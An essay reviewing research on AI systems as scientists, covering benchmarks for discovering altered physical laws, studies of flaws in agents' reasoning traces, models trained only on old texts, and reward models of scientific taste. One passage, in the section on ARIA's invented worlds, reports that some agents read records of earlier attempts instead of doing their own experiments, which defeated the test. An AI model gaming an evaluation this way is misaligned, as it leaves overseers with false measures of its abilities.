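Zhang chose what the models would observe, but a scientist also has to decide which experiments to do. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) left this decision to the model. They altered 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones. In an altered law of gravity, for example, the force might fall with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses two masses and a distance, and a program returns the force. If doubling the distance cuts the force to 35 percent of its earlier value, rather than 25 percent, the model can work out that the power is 1.5.

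Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the program returns the quantity that the law describes. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the model has to infer it from data such as an object's motion, using other equations that Zheng and colleagues supply. An answer is correct only if it is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants.

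Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, with four runs each. GPT-5 did best, solving 75.9 percent of the tasks. It found 87.5 percent of the hardest laws in the simplest setting, but only 40.3 percent in the most complex one. GPT-5 therefore had more difficulty working out what its measurements meant than finding a formula.

Two of the other models provide a rough test of whether training on verifiable rewards carries over to science. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model and differ mainly in R1's training on such rewards. V3 solved 8.9 percent of the tasks, while R1 solved 43.4 percent. The reward training did not involve designing experiments, so at least some of its benefit seems to have carried over.

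But NewtonBench resembles mathematics more than most science does. A program returns the result of every experiment immediately, and in the main test the results contain no measurement errors. When Zheng and colleagues added even small random errors, the models' accuracy fell sharply. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also points out that the model already knows which variables matter in each task. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, the designers have solved most of the hard problem before the model begins.

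Letting the models write and run code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8 to 18.9 percent but lowered the score of o4-mini, a stronger model, from 47.8 to 45.1 percent. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models stopped exploring too early and used the code to refine a wrong formula.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the newest NewtonBench scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They tested three models in November 2026. With an ordinary set-up, the best, Muse-Glimmer-30B, solved 66.5 percent of the tasks. None of the three was its developer's most powerful model, so these scores do not show how far the best systems have progressed since GPT-5.

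### Several hidden rules at once

Each NewtonBench task involves finding one law. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested whether AI could untangle several at once. They work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research in the United Kingdom. They built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, which they keep secret so that future models cannot learn them in training.

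The system that explores these worlds is called Albert. It is an AI agent, which means that a language model acts in repeated steps with tools, in this case three to six simulated instruments. The model takes on different roles in turn:

- An explorer makes the first observations.
- A theorist proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
- A director picks the most useful hypothesis to test, or decides that the theory is complete.
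- A technician carries out the chosen experiment without changing the plan.
- A chronicler summarises old results when the records become too long for the model to read.

After the explorer's first pass, the other roles repeat for up to 24 hours. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and scored it by the number of rules it found in its best run. Two language models counted the rules, and people checked many of the results.

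GPT-5.5 discovered all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash discovered two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of those rules were not found by any model. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and Rowstron and Chadha saw a significant increase in performance over the six months before June 2026.

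These results count against the idea that language models can only find simple variations on rules they have already seen, since Rowstron and Chadha designed the rules to be completely unlike those on Earth. However, the rules are secret, so outsiders cannot check how different they are. The scoring is also generous. It counts only the best of three runs, but a scientist with three conflicting theories would not know which was best. It also has no penalty for false rules, so a model that finds three true rules and adds two false ones gets the same score as one that reports only the three true rules.

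Rowstron and Chadha had to redesign the set-up after some agents looked through the records of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments. This is sensible in a real laboratory, but it defeats the purpose of the test. Tests based on historical discoveries can be contaminated in a similar way, when the answer is already in a model's training data.

The second ARIA test, Alloy, tests optimisation rather than the discovery of laws. An agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. Each experiment gives slightly inaccurate measurements of four properties, such as hardness and conductivity. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and each one after that lowers the score. The final score uses the material's true properties, so an agent that trusts one lucky measurement will do badly.

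Rowstron and Chadha tested two OpenAI models and two Gemini models, with 50 runs for each combination of model and set-up. Some set-ups let the agent write code, some let it remember general advice from earlier runs, and some did both. These additions brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average when it could write code, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of its programs were also too big to finish. The baseline was an ordinary optimisation program rather than a human. Rowstron and Chadha wrote it for the task with the help of a coding tool.

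Alloy has the same kind of score as the materials and protein problems, so it provides little evidence about an agent's ability to form theories. It does test whether an agent can judge when another experiment is worth running, which AlphaZero's games did not require.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

A formula can predict well without being the right law, as Ptolemy's astronomy did for centuries. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at how often language models produce such formulas. They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with data and formulas that scientists had published. They tested 14 models on each problem in two ways.

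In the first test, the model received existing scientific data and had to propose a formula, which Huang and colleagues then tried on data the model had not seen. For measures of error, they used this score, which cannot go below zero:

score = 1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula ÷ error of the best published formula)

The best published formula scores 0.5, and a perfect prediction scores 1. If the published formula has an error of 10 and the model's has an error of 8, the model scores 0.6. GPT-6 averaged 0.51, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.50, and the other 12 models scored lower.

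Of all the tests in invented worlds and simulated laboratories, this one comes closest to having a human baseline, and the best model roughly matched it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which is measured against the best of several published formulas, and also to scientists, who may have wanted their formulas to do more than predict accurately. A model may also have memorized a published formula and made small improvements to it. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of the variables, it could reproduce 44.1 percent of the best published formulas.

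For the second test, Huang and colleagues used AI agents to alter the published formulas, for instance by adding a term for how earthquake shaking fades with distance. They built a simulator for each new law, with errors like those in the real data, and let the models choose experiments. A model got half marks for finding the published formula without the new terms, three quarters for finding most of the new terms as well, and full marks for the whole law.

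GPT-6 averaged 72.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7 percent. The scores include partial credit, so GPT-6's average doesn't mean that it found 72.5 percent of the laws. A model that gave the published formula every time would score 50 percent, which is roughly what most of the other models scored. GPT-6 seems to have gone well beyond the published formulas, and its lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 58.3 percent, was too large to be easily explained by chance.

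Huang and colleagues also checked whether the formulas from the first test made scientific sense. For each problem, they listed requirements from published research, and a language model checked each formula against the list. When two models worked on the same problem, the one that predicted better also met more of the requirements 53.6 percent of the time (counting ties as half), close to the 50 percent expected by chance. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's most accurate formula included a peak that does not exist.

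The same gap appears in DiscoverPhysics, another set of simulated worlds, where a model watches particles move and has to write down the law and explain it in words. Yu and colleagues devised a new set-up that made Gemini 3.7 Flash's predictions about ten times more accurate, but the average score for its explanations fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506. Developers who reward models only for accurate predictions therefore risk training them to find formulas that fit the data but misdescribe the world.

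Weaker models also had trouble choosing between formulas. During their runs, they proposed laws as good as those of the leading models, but then submitted worse ones. This fits the view of Shalyt and colleagues that having ideas is easier than judging them.

### How agents treat their evidence

All these tests judge the final answer, but an agent can reach a correct answer by luck or a wrong one despite careful work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) also studied how AI agents reasoned, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains.

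In four of the domains, the agent mostly has to follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts or operating a real atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, map a hidden network of electrical resistors, or identify the metal ions dissolved in a sample. In the last of these, the agent adds chemicals, heats the sample and watches for changes in colour or for solids to form. A program calculates what happens from real chemical data, and the sample is too small for the agent to try everything. Planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought falls somewhere between the two groups.

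Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, each in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, passes its instructions to the tools and returns the results. With enough guidance, the best agents came close to full marks on some of the procedural tasks. On the broadest versions of the ion and molecule tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 percent.

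To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues sampled traces, the written records of the runs. A language model labelled the steps in each trace, such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and marked how the steps were connected.

| What happens in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
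| The agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| The agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one trace, an agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. In another, the agent's proposed molecule should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the difference and submitted the molecule anyway.

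The 68 percent figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored, and a long trace offers many opportunities to ignore some. Also, agents whose first hypothesis was correct would have had no reason to revise it. Still, it is a bad sign that agents left evidence unused in 60 percent of traces from the hypothesis-testing domains, where using the evidence was the main part of the task.

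Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to help the agents by starting them partway through a successful run. In some procedural tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. In the ion and molecule tasks, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Without help, an agent's chance of succeeding every time on these tasks fell below 5 percent within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row.

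### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot repair these failures. They used separate questions to test the models' knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then built a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation in success that this statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

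These percentages depend on what Ríos-García and colleagues compared. The three models differed greatly in ability, but the two scaffolds were similar. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and its instructions to the tools as a single text, and in the other it sent the instructions in a structured format. Comparing three similar models in two very different scaffolds could have given the opposite result.

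Yu and colleagues tested a more ambitious scaffold. After each experiment, the scaffold checks whether the result supports or contradicts each existing hypothesis, and the model updates its confidence in each one. When the model needs a new hypothesis, it writes four and chooses one, considering which results each one explains and whether it suggests a new direction. The model must review the whole record before it submits an answer.

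This scaffold raised all three models' scores on NewtonBench, from 37.7 to 53.0 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 46.6 to 60.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 66.5 to 72.1 percent for Muse-Glimmer-30B. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent. So scaffolds can fix some of the failures that Ríos-García and colleagues found. But the choice of model mattered more, since Muse-Glimmer-30B scored higher with an ordinary scaffold than either Gemini model did with the new one. Even with the new scaffold, Muse-Glimmer-30B found only 16.7 percent of the hardest laws in the most complex systems.

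The study by Ríos-García and colleagues has other limits. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also labeled the traces. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7 percent of the time, but an expert had already adjusted the labeling instructions until the labels matched that expert's own reading. A written trace may also leave out some of the reasoning that led to an answer.

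Most importantly, Ríos-García and colleagues did not measure human scientists in the same way, so their study shows that these agents often reasoned badly, but not that they reasoned worse than scientists do. They write that agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but the human experts in the study only labelled and checked traces and did not attempt the tasks. People also ignore evidence and hold on to refuted ideas. By the study's standard, Prout's followers failed to revise a belief, yet they turned out to be partly right.

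### Unfamiliar games and how far they resemble research

Results from older models can go out of date quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 test shows. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does, what the rules are and how to win. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) lists it alongside NewtonBench as a test of agents that learn about a world through experiments.

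The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2 percent for the model in its title. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard scaffold for comparing models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with another scaffold, which used OpenAI's methods for managing what information stays available to the model. The gap between Astra's two scores is another reason not to treat the 1.5 percent as true of scaffolds in general.

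Playing these games is like research in that the player cannot look up the answer, has to act to learn, and must give up wrong ideas about the rules to make progress. Ríos-García and colleagues found older models weak in these abilities. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months suggests that the weakness was not permanent, though nobody has yet labelled the newer models' traces in the same way.

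The games also leave out much of what makes research difficult. Their designers made sure that people could solve each one. An action takes moments and has a clear result, whereas an experiment on mice can take months and still be ambiguous. A game ends when the player wins, but chemists had no comparable signal when they finally understood chlorine. And since people can solve every game, a perfect score would show that AI had caught up with ordinary players, not that it had surpassed scientists.

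Invented worlds can be made more like research by letting the model decide what is relevant. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test that takes place in a room with three movable balls and a grey tile. In one version of the room, ordinary physics applies and the tile is only decoration. Fourteen other versions each change one physical law. The agent has to consider which objects matter as well as how they behave.

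Even in an invented world, the examiner needs to know the answer in advance, so the hidden rules use concepts that people already have. NewtonBench changes the power of distance in a formula, and Decay World applies one rate of loss to familiar quantities such as temperature. A model can find these rules without inventing a new concept, as scientists did with the isotope and curved spacetime. A designer could in principle build a world that can be understood only through a new concept, but would have to think of that concept first. The designer would also need a fair way to mark a theory that described the same world in different terms.

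## Models trained only on the past

Some past discoveries, such as general relativity, required new concepts. Researchers can test whether a language model could make such a discovery only if the model has not already read about it, so some train models entirely on older texts.

### The 1911 test and the Einstein Test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He meant it as a test of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities. Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that the test would identify superintelligence instead. If Musk is right, a pass would be strong evidence that AI can form new conceptual frameworks, but a failure would show little, since almost no physicist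 alive in 1911 came up with general relativity either.

The choice of cutoff year also matters. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the amount that general relativity gives. A system trained on those papers would already have the axiom that Zahavy thinks language models cannot reach, and would only have to work out the rest of the theory. A 1906 cutoff would be a much harder test.

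In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training method to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it. The system may not learn from anything else.
3. The testing team explains the problem that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which clues turned out to matter.
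4. Other experts act as research assistants. When the system asks for an experiment, they supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them.
5. The team compares the system's answer with the historical one. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent or better.

The fourth step improves on BACON and AI Feynman, whose designers chose the data for them. But Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues leave many details open, including the time limit and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of the data would be a significant challenge.

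### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla tried a small version of this experiment in a 2026 project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on old physics texts, taught it to answer questions, and used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about experiments that 19th-century physics could not explain. No program can check such reasoning, so a modern language model judged the answers.

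Hla's prompts laid out the observations and the classical assumptions they contradicted. One prompt covered the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, as it should if light were a continuous wave. The energy of each electron depends instead on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. GPT-1900's answer was that light is made up of definite quantities of energy. Given Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, the model produced the suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

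Hla gives several reasons to be cautious about these answers. Text that only sounds right can fool the judge. The prompts framed much of the problem for the model. Although the first stage of training used old texts, later stages exposed the model to modern influence.

The framing is the most serious of these problems. As Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong, and Hla's prompts narrowed the choice by listing the assumptions in question. The elevator prompt revealed even more, because it supplied the comparison between a closed box on Earth and one accelerating through space. Thinking of that comparison was a large part of Einstein's achievement, and the equivalence is fairly easy to see once someone has made it.

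The judge can also leak the answer to the model during training. Suppose the model writes nine times out of ten that light is a continuous wave, and once that it comes in packets. A judge with knowledge of modern physics will probably prefer the answer about packets, and training will then make answers like it more common, even if the model's reasoning didn't support it. Hla also used a physics test to decide which stage of training to keep. The model described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* comes from the point where its score on that test peaked. Physicists in 1900 had neither a judge nor a test like these to help them choose among their guesses.

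According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model, trained on 22 billion tokens, also "includes some post-1900 data", so Hla trained a stricter version. Such leaks are hard to prevent because a book catalogued under 1895 may be a reprint with a modern introduction. Even a small leak can do a lot of damage. If 0.001 percent of GPT-1900's training text were modern, that would be 220,000 tokens, enough for a couple of books on physics.

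### How much old text there is

Hla's model and the others trained only on old texts are tiny by current standards. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes Mr. Chatterbox, which was trained on 28,035 books published before 1900. *History LLMs* describes a family of models with a cutoff close to the one Hassabis suggested. *GPT-1905* is Hla's model with a slightly later cutoff, chosen to include some of Planck's and Lorentz's work but exclude special relativity. The largest is talkie, which its developers present in *Introducing talkie*.

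| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1900 | 0.34 billion | 2.9 billion | 9 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 7 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 12 |
| History LLMs | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 |
| talkie | 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |

A common rule of thumb, from 2022 DeepMind research, is that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter to make good use of its size. By that standard, the first three models had too little text even for their few parameters. DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models on NewtonBench, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie and over 600 times as many as GPT-1900. Developers can train a model on the same texts several times, as Hla did with his physics collection, but repetition adds less than new text.

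A later cutoff gives these models more text to learn from but leaves fewer discoveries to test them on. Talkie's training texts run to the end of 1930, so they could cover general relativity, which rules out Hassabis's test. Talkie could still be tested on whether it can anticipate nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938. Its developers want to know whether such models can come up with inventions made after their cutoff, and Willison reports that they cite Hassabis's question. They have also measured how surprising short descriptions of later historical events are to talkie.

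Language is another limitation. Hla's models and talkie were trained only on English text, but Einstein and Planck wrote in German, and the mathematics that Grossmann showed Einstein came from a paper two Italians published in French. A model trained on every English newspaper from 1911 could still lack most of what Einstein used.

Because the models are so weak, their failures are hard to interpret. A model of GPT-1900's size would probably fail to derive general relativity even if its training data included modern textbooks. Researchers could check this by training a second model of the same size on modern text and giving it the same problems. If neither model could do the derivation, GPT-1900's failure would not be evidence about whether AI can make conceptual leaps. Talkie's developers planned to release a model in the summer of 2026 that is as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but even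 that would be much weaker than the models that failed in Decay World.

### Hiding the names instead

Researchers can also test a modern model and try to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms of their fields. A modern model reasons much better than talkie, but it may still recognise the discovery behind the puzzle.

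*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), published in October, includes a small test of how much the names matter. A modern model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new framework. Three of the five episodes were historical:

- Distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected. Either an unknown "dark energy" is speeding up the expansion of the universe, or grey dust was dimming their light.
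- Experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The choice was between Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether.
- An alloy produced a pattern that no ordinary crystal should produce. Either its atoms had a new kind of order, now called a quasicrystal, or several ordinary crystals had grown together.

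The other two episodes were invented. The model received each episode 12 times in each of three versions. The first version kept the real names, the second replaced them, and the third also removed the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, figures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
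| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystal or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it could recognise the episode and otherwise did no better than chance overall. The exception, special relativity, supports this interpretation because it contains the expression 1/√(1 − v²), which a model can recognise whatever the symbols are called. Without that episode, the score with the names replaced would be about 35 percent.

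But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also got 83 percent on the invented episodes when they had their original names, and those answers were not in any history book. Words like "dust" carry information about how a thing behaves, so replacing them removes information that a model could use to reason as well as to remember. Human physicists might also do worse with meaningless labels, but nobody tested them.

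The test is also very small. The 60 answers in each version come from only five questions, and the model is far from the strongest available. The model also only had to choose between two finished explanations, which is easier than inventing one. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust a modern model's apparent rediscovery of a famous theory unless someone has checked how that model performs with the names removed.

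### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Other researchers argue that more text would not help, because language models lack something that discovery requires. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (August 2026), Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models cannot make the leap to new axioms, but disagree with him about why. Their paper is a theoretical argument with no new experiment.

They start with Max Planck's work of 1900 on the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics gave every possible frequency of light the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no highest frequency, so the total energy would be infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy then becomes:

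hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

At low frequencies, this is almost equal to kT. But at the temperature of the sun's surface, a packet of ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 nanometres has about 12 times as much energy as kT. Packets that large are rare, and the average falls to about 0.005 percent of the classical value, so the total stays finite.

Balani and Panda argue that Planck could not have found packets of energy by induction, because he already had a formula that fitted the measurements without them. He could not have deduced them either, because classical physics assumes that energy is continuous. He also did not need a thought experiment like Einstein's about falling off a roof, so they conclude that not every such discovery requires physical imagination. They add, citing a reply to Zahavy, that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, using quantum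 field theory. This is a good objection to the claim that physical imagination is necessary, though Feynman used physics that did not exist in 1911.

Their own proposal is that a system can produce a new axiom only if its errors cost it something physical. If ε is the size of an error and E_cost is the energy the system spends, they require:

∂E_cost/∂ε > 0

This means the penalty for an error must grow with its size, so that a bad theory eventually becomes too hard to keep. A language model uses the same energy on a right answer as on a wrong one. Balani and Panda cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on Meta's Llama models. The largest model answered 100 percent of familiar physics questions correctly but only 17 percent of the most unfamiliar ones. Its uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy, differed by just 0.011 between the two groups. A model that gives each of two words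 a 50 percent chance has an entropy of 0.69.

This shows that the model did not detect when a problem was beyond its abilities. That is a weakness in a scientist, but it does not show that a model needs to lose energy when it makes errors. Training already changes a model when it makes mistakes, and Yu and colleagues found that a scaffold can make an agent reconsider a theory that conflicts with the evidence. Balani and Panda propose tests of their idea but have not run them.

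Their historical examples do not support the proposal well either. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose methods Planck borrowed, suffered professionally for defending the existence of atoms, but he was right, so his troubles did not come from an error. Historians of physics such as Helge Kragh have found that Planck was responding to new measurements in 1900 that disagreed with the accepted formula. The infinite total does not seem to have motivated him. He first found a formula that fitted the measurements and then looked for a theory to justify it. An ordinary prediction error started the process, which makes Planck's discovery look more accessible to a machine than Balani and Panda suggest, though the machine would still need a reason to look for a deeper explanation once its formula fitted.

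### Hindsight and the known answer

Even a large model with perfectly clean data would have one advantage over Einstein, because the people running the test know which facts turned out to matter. They have to decide what to tell the model about the state of physics, and they may be tempted to choose those facts, such as the unexplained motion in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers in 1911 also could not explain small irregularities in the Moon's motion, but these turned out to come from changes in the speed of the Earth's rotation and had nothing to do with gravity. A fair test would include both puzzles without indicating which one was important.

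The same applies to the ether. Djajadikerta points out that after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment, many physicists at the time, including Michelson, thought the ether's effects must be hidden in some way. Textbooks often present the experiment as the end of the ether. Anyone who writes a prompt presenting the result as a contradiction in classical physics has already assumed Einstein's interpretation.

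Some discoveries began with theory rather than a puzzling observation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes in which particle physicists formed new concepts and finds that in four the reason was purely theoretical. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark because it made certain unwanted effects cancel out in their equations, and experimenters found it later. A test that always starts from surprising experiments, as Hla's did, would leave out such discoveries.

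Because the examiners know the answer, they also have a metric that physicists did not have. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a rival theory of gravity, which was simpler than Einstein's and respected the equality of the two kinds of mass. It did not explain Mercury's orbit, but neither did Newton's theory. An AI system that produced Nordström's theory would fail the Einstein Test immediately, but physicists at the time had to take the theory seriously. It predicted that gravity would not bend light, and the clearest evidence against it came from the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers saw the sun's gravity bend starlight.

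Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, also distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. General relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit was impressive because Einstein adjusted nothing to get the right number, but astronomers had known that number for decades. The bending of starlight was a real prediction that had to be tested during an eclipse, and theories gain acceptance by surviving such tests over many years. An AI system that writes down general relativity today is marked correct without having to wait for such a test.

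Knowing the answer matters most when developers run a system many times. Suppose it produces 1,000 theories and one of them is general relativity. The examiners would recognise it at once, but physicists in 1915 would have had no quick way to choose it from the rest. A fair version of the test would require the system to pick one theory itself, and would count how often it was wrong. It would also need discoveries that the developers had not used in training. Otherwise, the known answers would become another training reward, and a system could learn to reproduce famous breakthroughs without learning to recognise a new one.

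Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on very recent discoveries that they cannot have read about. This would solve the shortage of text, because the model could learn from almost everything people have written. It would also make leaks less likely, as long as the researchers had not already published their ideas. Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues propose going further by asking a system that passes the historical test to make new breakthroughs in a chosen field. But the more recent the discovery, the less certain anyone can be that it is right or important. For a theory as new as general relativity was in 1915, the examiners would have to rely on the judgement of other scientists.

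## Whether scientific judgement can be learned from scientists

Scientists decide which ideas to pursue, which papers to publish and which results to build on. Reviews, ratings and citations record many of these decisions. Developers might be able to train a model to predict scientists' judgements, then use its predictions as the single measure of success that science lacks.

### Turning comparisons into a score

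People often find it easier to say which of two ideas is better than to give each one a mark. A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. It gives every idea a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a scientist preferring idea a to idea b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if a is one point ahead, and 95 percent if a is three points ahead.

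The scores start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to make the scientists' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the scientist's choice. If a is one point ahead of b, the penalty is 0.31 if the scientist chose a and 1.31 if the scientist chose b. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together. The model is usually a language model that takes the text of an idea and outputs a number, so it can also score ideas that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning can then reward a second model for producing ideas with high scores.

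The reward model gives each idea a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle like Condorcet's, in which scientists prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It averages over such disagreements and always produces a consistent ranking, even if the scientists it learned from did not have one.

### A survey of 6,749 scientists

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses about their own research. They started with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and its background, but left out the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six AI models then proposed hypotheses. Each author received five of these and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability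 of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. In biology, it picked the idea that the scientist had rated more novel 69 percent of the time, more probable 67 percent of the time and more feasible 62 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the best existing reward model scored between 49 and 55 percent. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that, in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time.

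The model therefore predicted scientists' verdicts at least as well as one reviewer's verdict predicts another's. The comparison is loose because the reviewers read whole papers by other people, while the scientists in the survey rated short hypotheses about their own work.

A model could also agree with reviewers more often than the 61 percent of the time they agree with each other. Suppose each reviewer has a 73 percent chance of picking the paper in a pair that most reviewers would prefer. Two reviewers would both pick that paper about 53 percent of the time and both pick the other about 7 percent of the time, so they would agree roughly 61 percent of the time. A model that always picked the generally preferred paper would agree with a given reviewer 73 percent of the time. It could therefore predict other reviewers' preferences better than any single reviewer could, because it has none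 of their individual quirks.

Such a model would still repeat any mistake that most scientists make. When Dan Shechtman observed the pattern of a quasicrystal in 1982, other researchers were hostile to the finding for several years, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. He received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. A reward model trained on crystallographers' opinions from 1983 would probably have given his idea a very low score.

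The survey shows some preferences that a model could learn. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true. This may partly be good judgement, since they had already tested their own hypotheses. In deciding which ideas to adopt, they gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI models' ideas, even when they rated the quality just as highly.

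General-purpose language models rated ideas differently from the scientists. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists, and the correlation between any model's ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models rated most ideas fairly good and rarely used the ends of the scale. They may also use different criteria. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do.

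### Training on citations

Citations provide far more of scientists' judgements than a survey could. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to build 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model called Scientific Judge reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, much as DeepSeek-R1 did when it was trained on mathematics.

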